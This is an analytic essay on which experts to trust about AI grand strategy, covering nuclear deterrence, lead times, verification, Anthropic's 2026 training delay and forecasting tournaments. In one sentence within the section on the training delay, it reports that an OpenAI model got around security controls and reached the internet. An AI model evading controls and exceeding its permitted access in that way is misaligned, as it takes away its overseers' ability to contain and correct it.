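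Officials and officers are in a similar position. They may have published nothing on AI, but they know how long a government takes to reach a decision and what an army does with equipment it did not ask for. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends less on the technology than on "the assimilation process". A feast is no use, he said, to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Because Danzig has run a navy, his testimony carries more weight on the premise about military adoption than it would on whether the expected AI capabilities will arrive.

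### Divisions within each group

"Capability forecaster" covers people with quite different skills. Machine-learning researchers can explain why a training method works and what might stop it from working at a larger scale. Generalist forecasters, who predict elections and epidemics as well as AI, often cannot, but they practise turning mixed evidence into probabilities and are scored once the outcomes are known. Researchers are therefore the better people to ask whether today's methods could produce an AI that plans its own research. Estimating the chance that this will happen before 2029 also requires evidence about investment, electricity supply, regulation and how long earlier trends lasted. A researcher may have no special knowledge of any of these, while a generalist has at least practised weighing them together.

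Strategists differ at least as much. Deterrence theorists study the logic of threats, area specialists know one country's language, institutions and history, and practitioners have conducted negotiations or run military operations. The RAND critics argued that a threat of sabotage cannot deter a state that would lose its programme either way, and a theorist is the right person to check that. A China specialist should judge whether Beijing would regard an American company's data centre as a legitimate target. If an intelligence recursion might last only a few months, someone who has worked in a crisis can best judge whether a government could notice it, agree on what it meant and order an attack in that time.

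These divisions matter most when a proposal cites "experts" from the right broad field. A well-known deterrence theorist who says that China would never dare to attack is a strategist making a strategic claim, but may know less about China than many diplomats do.

### Trespassing, and questions that nobody owns

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) describes people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this and found no such effect. An expert, in Ballantyne's sense, needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Experts can still be wrong, as Newton was in many of his views even though he was an expert on the physics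 of his day.

Ballantyne thinks the less obvious cases may do more harm than Pauling's. They involve "hybridized questions", which require evidence or skills from two or more fields. Experts in one of the fields recognise part of the question as their own and do not notice how much of it belongs to other fields. Most questions in AI grand strategy are hybridized. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning (2018) advise such experts to acquire the missing expertise or avoid confident answers. Ballantyne does not object to experts investigating these questions. A machine-learning researcher may reasonably study deterrence and ask what would happen if a data centre were attacked, but needs more than a background in machine learning to claim 90% certainty about the answer.

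An obvious reply is that nobody has ever deterred a bid for superintelligence, so no one owns the subject and no one can trespass on it. The economist Noah Smith makes a more general form of this objection in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion. He asks who assigns property rights over intellectual territory, and complains that Ballantyne neglects the good that outsiders do.

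Breaking the new question into premises answers part of this. A race to superintelligence would be new, but people have studied electricity use, treaty inspection, alliance politics and break-ins to computer networks for decades. A writer who calls the whole subject unprecedented and then guesses how inspectors catch treaty violations is still trespassing on the field of people who study inspection.

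Takeoff speed is different, because nobody has seen AI research run without people. The reply is correct that outsiders have no group to defer to on this premise, but that does not justify confidence in their own answers. If expertise requires enough evidence to answer a question reliably, nobody is an expert on takeoff speed, and machine-learning researchers should be as modest about it as everyone else. Their views still deserve more attention than most people's, because they know about some of the factors involved, such as how often experiments have to wait for computing power.

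Smith is right that outsiders can do a lot of good. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, with his geologist son Walter and two chemists, proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs. Many palaeontologists resisted the idea, which most scientists now accept. But Alvarez's team included a geologist, and its case rested on a new kind of evidence rather than on his Nobel Prize in physics. The team had found a layer of clay unusually rich in iridium, a metal that is rarer on the Earth's surface than in asteroids. This fits the compromise Levy and Varley reach in *Mind the guardrails*, where they argue that outsiders can defend themselves by pointing to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must also know how, and to whom, to defer. A reader can check whether the writer of a strategy paper has done this by seeing whether they name the people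 who disagree and take their reasons seriously.

### Futurists and traditionalists

Experts also disagree about which kind of evidence a premise needs, and so about who should judge it. *The Faultline Between Futurists and Traditionalists in National Security* (Meyers and Jackson, 2021) describes two camps in American defence debates. Futurists think that competition between great powers depends on leading in new technologies. They read scientific papers and technology magazines, extrapolate trends and expect sudden jumps. Traditionalists see technology as one of several means to security, prosperity and freedom. They rely on history and social science, and prefer to see how a device performs in war before calling it revolutionary. For example, they cite research that found cyberattacks had surprisingly little effect on the battlefields of Ukraine and Syria.

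Futurists and traditionalists do not correspond exactly to forecasters and strategists, since many futurists are security analysts who have never trained a model. The camps disagree about whether a technological lead decides who prevails, and about whether trends in technology or the record of past wars is better evidence on that question. President Trump stated the futurist view in September 2026 when he said "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. Treating this as a capability premise and asking only forecasters about it means siding with the futurists before the premise has been judged.

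The test can help here because the premise has parts that need different evidence. Forecasters can estimate how far ahead the leader's AI would be. Historians can judge whether leads of that size have won wars or forced concessions. The remaining dispute is whether AI would resemble the earlier technologies closely enough for their history to be a guide, and neither camp can settle that using only its own evidence.

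Meyers and Jackson recommend research that both camps would accept, such as war games in which people face crises involving weapons nobody has yet used. They mention games by Erik Lin-Greenberg which suggest that unmanned aircraft might make crises less likely to escalate. A game can show how players reason about a new weapon only if the organisers describe the weapon correctly, which requires technical advice. Traditionalists who go without that advice can badly misjudge a technology. Meyers and Jackson quote a writer who attacked Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, as an attempt to gain "the omniscience of a god". As far as they can tell from public reports, its purpose was to have computers analyse overhead images.

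Critics with a background in international relations similarly charge that writers on AI safety use the phrase "national security" without the scholarship behind it. They criticise Aschenbrenner, who treated superintelligence as a matter of national security. Scholars of "securitisation" hold that an issue comes to count as a security threat when influential people succeed in presenting it as one. On their view the label is a choice, so a government could apply it to the release of dangerous models, for example, but not to the rest of AI. The critics also object to an early 2025 essay in which Amodei argued that keeping chips from China could bring about a unipolar world, one with a single dominant power. Scholars have long disagreed about whether unipolar worlds are stable or provoke other states to unite against the leader.

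The charge is strongest against the essay on chips. Amodei allowed that the unipolar world might not last, but did not address whether it would be safe, which is a contested strategic premise. The charge does not show that the premise is false, and scholars of international relations have long disagreed about it, so choosing one to consult would mean choosing a side. The charge is weaker where the critics turn to military history. They argue that the US failed in Afghanistan despite an overwhelming technological advantage because it was willing to spend only so much on a limited war. But they concede that a large enough lead in AI might make winning cheap, and the Afghan war is no evidence of how large that lead would be, which is a capability premise.

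### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a very large body of data. The company would use the delay of at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

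The next day the AI Futures Project, a small research organisation known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published an estimate of what the delay would achieve. The project had proposed in July to put off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the project's model, and that this is probably a slight underestimate. Two to three days is about 5–7% of the six-week delay. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime.

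This is a capability premise, and Lifland's group is the right kind of source for it. The estimate also allows a comparison that no historical analogy could, because the group applied the same model to another of Amodei's measures. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on better ones. Lifland predicts that if it kept to this throughout takeoff, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Someone comparing only the lengths of the delays would have ranked the six-week delay above the 14-day wait. But these figures come from a model of a takeoff that has not happened, and Lifland describes the uncertainty in those for waiting periods as high.

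The estimate does not account for how other people will respond to the delay, which could matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect is two and a half days, and that the delay has a 2% chance of leading to an agreed slowdown of six months that would not otherwise happen. That chance is worth about 3.6 days on average, more than the direct effect. An equal chance that a rival would speed up and bring dangerous capabilities six months closer would cancel out that gain, and a model of AI research cannot show which chance is larger.

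The delay could influence others as a signal. In "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" (1997), Fearon distinguishes two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can sink costs, by giving up something a bluffer would not give up, or tie its hands, by making it harmful to itself to back down later. Anthropic may have done some of both. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway, in which case it sank few costs. Another made a tied-hands argument, replying that a sham would be scandalous after so public a statement and that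 someone inside would expose it.

The two-to-three-day estimate does not settle which commenter is right, because a delay that hardly affects when dangerous capabilities arrive could still weaken a company's market position by driving away customers. People who know Anthropic's training schedule could say what the company gave up. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators of the kind his September essay proposed, and they might be able to confirm that account.

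Another question is whether other companies will slow down in return. Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory is that job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's staying in front also induces others to race to superintelligence. Both are claims about competition between companies, so they need evidence from the industry more than from the history of deterrence.

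The evidence of reciprocity so far is hard to interpret. On the same day that Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders published one proposing limits on how far AI should surpass people. But OpenAI had already paused some work over safety concerns in August, days after Anthropic insisted that it had no need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Lotz reports that in September OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. OpenAI had its own reasons to slow down, and did so before Anthropic's announcement. It would be better evidence of reciprocity if a company with no such incident delayed its training and gave something up by doing so.

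China's response is the hardest to predict, and it is crucial on Lifland's view. Lifland thinks making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement with Beijing. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China". Lifland is a capability forecaster, but whether a pause would send that signal is a strategic question. To answer it, a reader needs to know how Chinese officials have understood American restraint before, and whether they would see a private company's decision as a signal from the US.

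Chinese reactions to Anthropic's earlier appeals were cool. When the company called for a pause in June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that it had reportedly filed to go public only days before. Amodei's September essay combined its call for a slowdown with a demand to keep advanced chips from China, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering", as Castillo and Chan report. Anthropic gave up little by making these appeals, so the reactions to them are weak evidence about the reaction to a delay in which it may have given up more.

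A first indication came from a forum in Hong Kong a few days after the November announcement. Drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reports that senior Chinese AI figures at the forum rejected a slowdown but saw room to cooperate with Washington on safety, for instance by agreeing on which AI incidents each side must report. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Gao's position gives the remark some weight, but only someone who follows the Party's internal debates could say whether it describes policy or just one adviser's opinion.

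## Premises that need both kinds of expertise

Some premises are mixed, meaning that neither group can judge them alone because they require both technical and strategic knowledge. To judge whether Beijing would attack an American AI project, a China specialist needs to know what that project could do to China. An engineer judging whether AI could find China's submarines needs to know how the Chinese navy would hide them. AI grand strategies rely on at least four mixed premises: whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, how long a lead would last, whether states can see how close a rival is, and what leaders will believe about AI.

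### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

If AI could not defeat a nuclear deterrent, the winner of an AI race would gain only subnuclear dominance, not a strategic monopoly. Winning the race, or stopping a rival from winning it, would then be worth less.

In the RAND and Perry World House volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so they make the size of armies and economies matter much less. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that AI had made vastly richer still could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed one.

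To escape retaliation, an attacker would need either a near-perfect defence or a "splendid first strike", which destroys all the enemy's nuclear weapons before it can launch them. Fearon doubts that AI could provide either. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, because nobody can rehearse the attack on the real targets. Fearon thinks that without such rehearsals, even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success.

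The defender would also respond. It could add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. It could get around a missile shield by delivering bombs in other ways, such as smuggling or underwater drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. One of Fearon's correspondents suggests that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

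Fearon compares the opposing view to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules. If a writer may credit AI with any power that physics allows, every defence fails by assumption. The complaint is fair, but people who argue that defences will hold can also assume what they need. For example, some nuclear forces need radio links, which an air gap can't protect, and Fearon says only that he would be surprised if there were no clever way to secure them. His argument mixes several kinds of claim, and readers should not accept all of them on a political scientist's authority.

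| Step in Fearon's argument | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| An attacker must destroy or stop nearly every warhead | Strategic: it depends on how much damage leaders would accept |
| AI could not find and hit every launcher at once | Technical |
| Decoys, air gaps and other delivery routes would work against an AI-equipped attacker | Technical |
| The defender would adopt them in time | Mixed |
| Nobody could know the odds without realistic tests | Technical: it depends on how far simulation can replace testing |
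| Leaders would not gamble on unknown odds | Strategic |

A small calculation shows why the attacker needs near-perfect reliability. Suppose the defender has 300 warheads and the attacker destroys each one independently with the same reliability. The chance that none survives is that reliability raised to the 300th power. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 game-theory paper, gives a formula for using this chance to decide whether to attack. If π is the chance that the strike fully disarms the enemy, V the attacker's gain from success, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the strike, then attacking is better than waiting when πV − (1 − π)D − I is above zero. The last column leaves out I.

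| Reliability per warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives | How large V must be before attacking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 6 | 0.2% | More than 400 times D |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | About 19 times D |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | About a third of D |

A weapon system that works 98 times in 100 would be nearly useless for this purpose, though excellent for most others. But the table treats any retaliation as equally bad, and strategists disagree about that. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described two schools of thought. Most academics hold that even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would do so much damage that destroying the rest would achieve little. US policy has long followed the other school, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Knowledge of AI doesn't help predict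 which school a president would follow.

The assumption of independence may also fail. Warheads share launchers, and Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200. If the 300 warheads were on 20 launchers with 15 each, a reliability of 98% per launcher would give a 67% chance that none survived. Failures can also have a common cause, such as a decoy that fools every sensor. At the extreme, if all 300 warheads survive or perish together, 98% reliability means a 98% chance of complete success and a 2% chance that the attacker faces retaliation from the whole arsenal. Shared failures can therefore make complete success more likely but the worst outcome much worse. They are also the hardest to test for, because even a hundred test firings at a practice range won't reveal a trick the enemy has kept secret.

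In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale, a former evaluator of AI models, argues against Fearon's conclusion and lists six things that an attacker must do. It must prevent the enemy from launching on warning, before the first warheads land. It must also destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks these tasks have been too expensive rather than impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country under attack can always afford to overwhelm the attacker's missile shield. If the interceptor cost $100,000, the attacker could afford enough of them for the shield to hold. AI could lower costs by doing most of the engineering, and Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s it could make military hardware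 ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture.

The numbers don't quite support this. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and a $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold cut. Pimpale's cost evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and overheads make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The remaining savings would have to come from production. Pimpale also expects savings there, because components such as the devices that satellites use to measure their orientation cost far more than their materials. But production also includes welding, assembly and launch operations, and Pimpale's forecast assumes no progress in robotics.

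Pimpale argues more convincingly that a strike and a shield help each other. If the strike destroys each warhead with 98% reliability, adding a shield that stops 90% of the survivors raises the chance that nothing gets through from 0.2% to about 55%, again assuming independence. Neither system would have to be close to perfect. The shield would still have to stop bombs that do not arrive by missile.

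The dispute over submarines is even more technical. Pimpale notes that radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine in some conditions, and that lasers can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow them. Winter-Levy replies that such drones have little endurance, that the oceans are getting noisier while submarines get quieter, and that a navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, adds on the same podcast that mobile launchers can hide under something as simple as netting over a road. None of these countermeasures requires advanced AI.

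Edward Geist of RAND, whom Fearon cites, goes further than calling the search difficult. He argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike may be beyond any computer. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* gives a reason to doubt such arguments. Results in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, mostly concern methods that solve every possible case of a problem, but a navy only has to find the submarines that exist. This objection applies less to a nuclear attacker than to most users of AI, because the attacker has to succeed almost every time against an enemy that deliberately makes the cases hard. Winter-Levy also thinks the problem is very hard but says he does not know if he would go as far as Geist.

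### How long would a lead last?

Fearon's argument also depends on the defender responding in time. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. If the attacker is faster, a window opens in which it might get away with a strike. The length of the window is the time the defender takes to notice and respond, minus the time the attacker takes to build.

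Suppose the attacker needs three years to build a missile shield and the defender notices after one. If the defender can respond with decoys and extra warheads in another year, it is ready a year before the shield is. If it needs ten years to build new submarines, it is exposed for eight years after the shield is finished. The second case is plausible. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the US formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. The paper adds that the US has developed, but chosen not to deploy, other deterrents that do not share the weaknesses of the present ones.

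How soon the defender notices depends on the kind of advance. Anyone with satellites would see a rival put thousands of interceptors into orbit. But Winter-Levy points out that if a state gets much better at analysing the images and signals it already collects, its rivals may not notice. For a strategist, an improvement in software that rivals don't notice could therefore be more dangerous than a large building programme.

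A lead can also shrink because others steal the leading model. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. He expects other countries to stay close behind the US by default, limited mainly by how much computing power they have for adapting and running AI. Capability forecasters can say how far ahead a model is, and security engineers can say how easily a spy could copy it. Judging what a government could do with a stolen model takes specialists on that country, because it depends on the country's industry and armed forces.

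The answer may therefore differ between rivals. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, another forum post, argues that nuclear weapons mainly gain a state time, which helps only if it can develop or deploy AI of its own. China probably could, so it would keep improving its deterrent as fast as the US found ways around it. Russia has many more warheads but almost no AI industry, and the post predicts that it will decline until nuclear weapons are almost its only source of influence. That forecast assumes that no other power, such as China, would supply Russia with AI, which is a question about alliances.

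### Can states see how close a rival is?

MAIM depends on states noticing a dangerous project early enough to sabotage it. In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to see. Progress may come in bursts that end before analysts understand them. The work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

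A state might then attack a rival that was stockpiling chips only for an ordinary cloud-computing service, or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. Its developers had spent much less on it than American companies spent on their leading models, and senior US officials said they were surprised. The case shows that a rival can do more with its chips than outsiders expect. It is weaker evidence that a rival could pull far ahead unseen, since R1 did not give China a dominant position.

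Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they do on escalation, that the danger comes from the race itself. They expect deterrence to motivate states to accept checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Data centres are hard to hide, but a rival that can see one learns only where to look. Brundage is hopeful about verification but doubts that outside signals alone could show whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes. He suggests that states account for how they use most of their chips, so that little unexplained "dark compute" remains. This would require cooperation that rivals might not offer until they trusted each other somewhat.

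A hypothetical example shows how the two groups' knowledge fits together. Suppose that one in 20 large Chinese projects is a real bid for superintelligence, and that an American warning system flags 90% of real bids and 10% of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. AI researchers can help estimate how well the warning signs track real capability, and intelligence analysts know how many of the signs they can collect. Neither the researchers nor the analysts can say whether a president would order sabotage on an alarm with a one-in-three chance of being right. That judgment requires people who know how leaders have acted on uncertain warnings.

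### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same volume as Fearon, distinguishes strategic reality, which is what AI can do, from strategic perception, which is what leaders expect it to do. He argues that perception matters more for deterrence. A state might attack if it wrongly believed its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it, while a state that wrongly dismissed a real danger would not. Even if Fearon is right about submarines and decoys, that would not prevent a war if leaders believed Pimpale.

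Beliefs about a weapon can change policy long before anyone builds it. Fearon reports that worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, although Winter-Levy says even the shield now under discussion could not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's. Pimpale expects fear of AI to have similar effects. States that doubted their deterrents might build more warheads, rely more on launching on warning and target one another's chip factories. These steps would raise the risk of war even if the feared capability never arrived.

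A forecaster's public claims are evidence about AI, but they can also influence what states do. Someone who announces that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world may persuade a foreign government to prepare sabotage, whether or not the claim is true. Mueller advises whichever country is ahead to avoid overselling what AGI could do. He concedes that the US government has little control over this, because AI companies speak more loudly and need to attract investors.

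But leaders may not believe forecasters, and may not react with fear if they do. Rendall and colleagues think officials without experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the US reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case, China would want to spy on American laboratories rather than wreck them.

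Judging which of these reactions is likely requires evidence about particular people. Pruet and colleagues sensibly interviewed senior national security leaders about how they view AI, but interviews with Americans reveal little about the Chinese leadership. Evidence of what Chinese officials believe would come from what they read, whom they consult and what they pay for. A survey of AI researchers would be relevant only if those officials had seen it and taken it seriously.

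### Does speed make the race safer?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be more stable. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She would shorten it by moving quickly and letting others observe progress. AGI could then help prevent wars by simulating how each side would interpret the other's actions. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, because companies that fear losing will test their systems less and guard them badly, and armed forces will hand decisions to machines. He warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a clash before people understand what is happening.

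Kreps and Brundage are partly talking about different quantities: Kreps is concerned with how long the dangerous period lasts, and Brundage with how dangerous each year of it is. If the yearly risk of a major war is 2%, the total risk over 20 years is about 33%. Racing that halves the period to ten years lowers that total only if the yearly risk stays below about 4%, roughly double the original rate. Neither Kreps nor Brundage estimates how much racing would change the yearly risk.

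Kreps and Brundage also expect different technologies at different times. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Kreps's dates are right, hurrying could save many years of uncertainty. If Brundage's are right, so little time was left when he wrote that hurrying would gain little. Much of their disagreement is about the timeline, though a reader could mistake it for a dispute between two theories of international stability.

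Some of Kreps's other premises need separate support. She assumes enough openness for key governments to follow progress, but admits that a state might put itself at a disadvantage if it disclosed its work while its rival kept quiet. Her claim that AGI would predict crises well is about capability, and two strategists in the same volume doubt it. Fearon thinks whether war breaks out depends on too many unseen interactions, and Mueller thinks history offers too few cases to learn from. Evaluators could test part of the claim by scoring AI forecasts of smaller disputes.

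Kreps's historical example also poses a problem for her argument. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to uncertainty, but they happened after the atomic bomb had arrived. This suggests that reaching a new technology quickly does not end the uncertainty about how rivals will use it.

### Handing a premise from one group to the other

The RAND and Perry World House volume leaves the definition of AGI to each contributor. Kreps uses the term for a system that plans and predicts, Mueller for one that can improve itself, and Fearon for anything from present machine learning to superintelligence. Before strategists can say how China would respond to "AGI", they have to decide what AGI can do, and different strategists will make different assumptions.

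A better way is for forecasters to describe what a state could do with the capability, to whom, how reliably and by when, and for strategists to judge how governments would respond if it existed. For the submarine problem, the description might read: "By 2035 the US can locate every Chinese missile submarine at sea to within five kilometres, for 30 days at a time, if China hides them as it does now. China can see the satellites and drones but does not know how well they work." AI researchers and ocean engineers can estimate how likely this is. China specialists can say whether Beijing would build more launchers, attack the satellites or do nothing, and people who have advised presidents can say whether a president would act on the information.

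The premise then has to go back to the engineers. If the strategists expect China to use decoys, the engineers must estimate how much worse the tracking would become, and that estimate may change what the strategists think an American president would do. A few rounds are usually enough to show whether the outcome depends on a technical fact or on a decision. In a RAND report on AI and warfare, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) offer a useful starting list by breaking AI's effect on war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. A forecast of how AI would affect each contest is much more useful to a strategist than a date for AGI.

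When forecasters or strategists fill in the other group's part of a premise without saying so, the result can look like a finding. Pimpale argues that more accurate, less powerful warheads could reduce the deaths from a first strike to tens of thousands, and that this is "well within the range of wars nations are willing to start". The death toll is a technical matter, but whether a president would order a surprise nuclear attack because it might kill only that many is not, and conventional wars with similar death tolls hardly settle it. Winter-Levy points out that the US did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, and Lalwani doubts that a president would accept without question an AI's claim to have found every Chinese weapon.

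Strategic models can have the opposite fault. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that deterrence fails in a race to AGI because the loser has no credible second strike. The paper reaches this result by assuming that the winner dominates the loser in every domain, so that coming second is worth roughly nothing. The mathematics may be sound, but Fearon and Pimpale disagree about the assumption. If Fearon is right, the loser can still retaliate, and the calculation must again include the damage term D.

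A strategist who does not accept the description may count the forecaster's doubts a second time. The same risk arose with Delaney's sabotage premise. For example, a strategist who thinks tracking every submarine is unrealistic may put the chance of a Chinese attack on the satellites at 5%, but would say 50% if asked to assume that the tracking worked. The reader can guard against this by asking the strategist to describe a world where the capability exists before giving a number.

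Nobody can write an operational description of an invention that nobody has thought of, and a superintelligence might produce many such inventions. Forecasters can still describe the effect and leave the means open, as in "by some method, the US can find every submarine". Strategists can judge the response to such a capability almost as well as the response to a named device, though they would need to know whether China could anticipate it. The forecaster's probability will be much less certain, because it cannot be based on the physics of a particular sensor.

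## How reliable each group has been on its own questions

After giving each part of a premise to the right experts, a reader still has to decide how far to believe their answers. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree about something the layperson can't judge directly. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments and how well they answer each other, how many other experts agree, their credentials, any interests or biases, and their track records.

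Goldman thinks the track record may be the best of these. Many expert claims become easy for non-experts to check with time. Someone who can't calculate the date of a solar eclipse can still go outside on the predicted day and look.

Arguments and credentials do less than track records to settle disputes about AI strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja have an answer to nearly every objection to MAIM, and a layperson who sides with whoever replied last will keep changing sides. A professorship shows that someone knows a field's evidence, but not that they are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.

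### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war or superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI actually achieved.

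| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about three in 100,000 that all four would happen. But all four could have happened because language models improved much faster than expected, so the record is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

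The participants overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, though it did not beat trend extrapolation either. A panel's median therefore deserves more trust than a single forecaster quoted in a strategy paper.

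The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run dangers deserved most trust. They found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions about 2024 and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the tournament vindicated neither optimists nor pessimists about AI.

### Forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters. One of its questions concerns the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon of any model would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted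 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

Trend extrapolation has also underestimated the pace of progress. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, a rate that *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes as overtaken by early 2026. The horizon at 50% success was about an hour in March 2025, so at that rate it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR has changed its tasks since 2025, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

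People disagree about what these horizons mean. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task changes the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times, however, could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and appear as equal steps on METR's chart.

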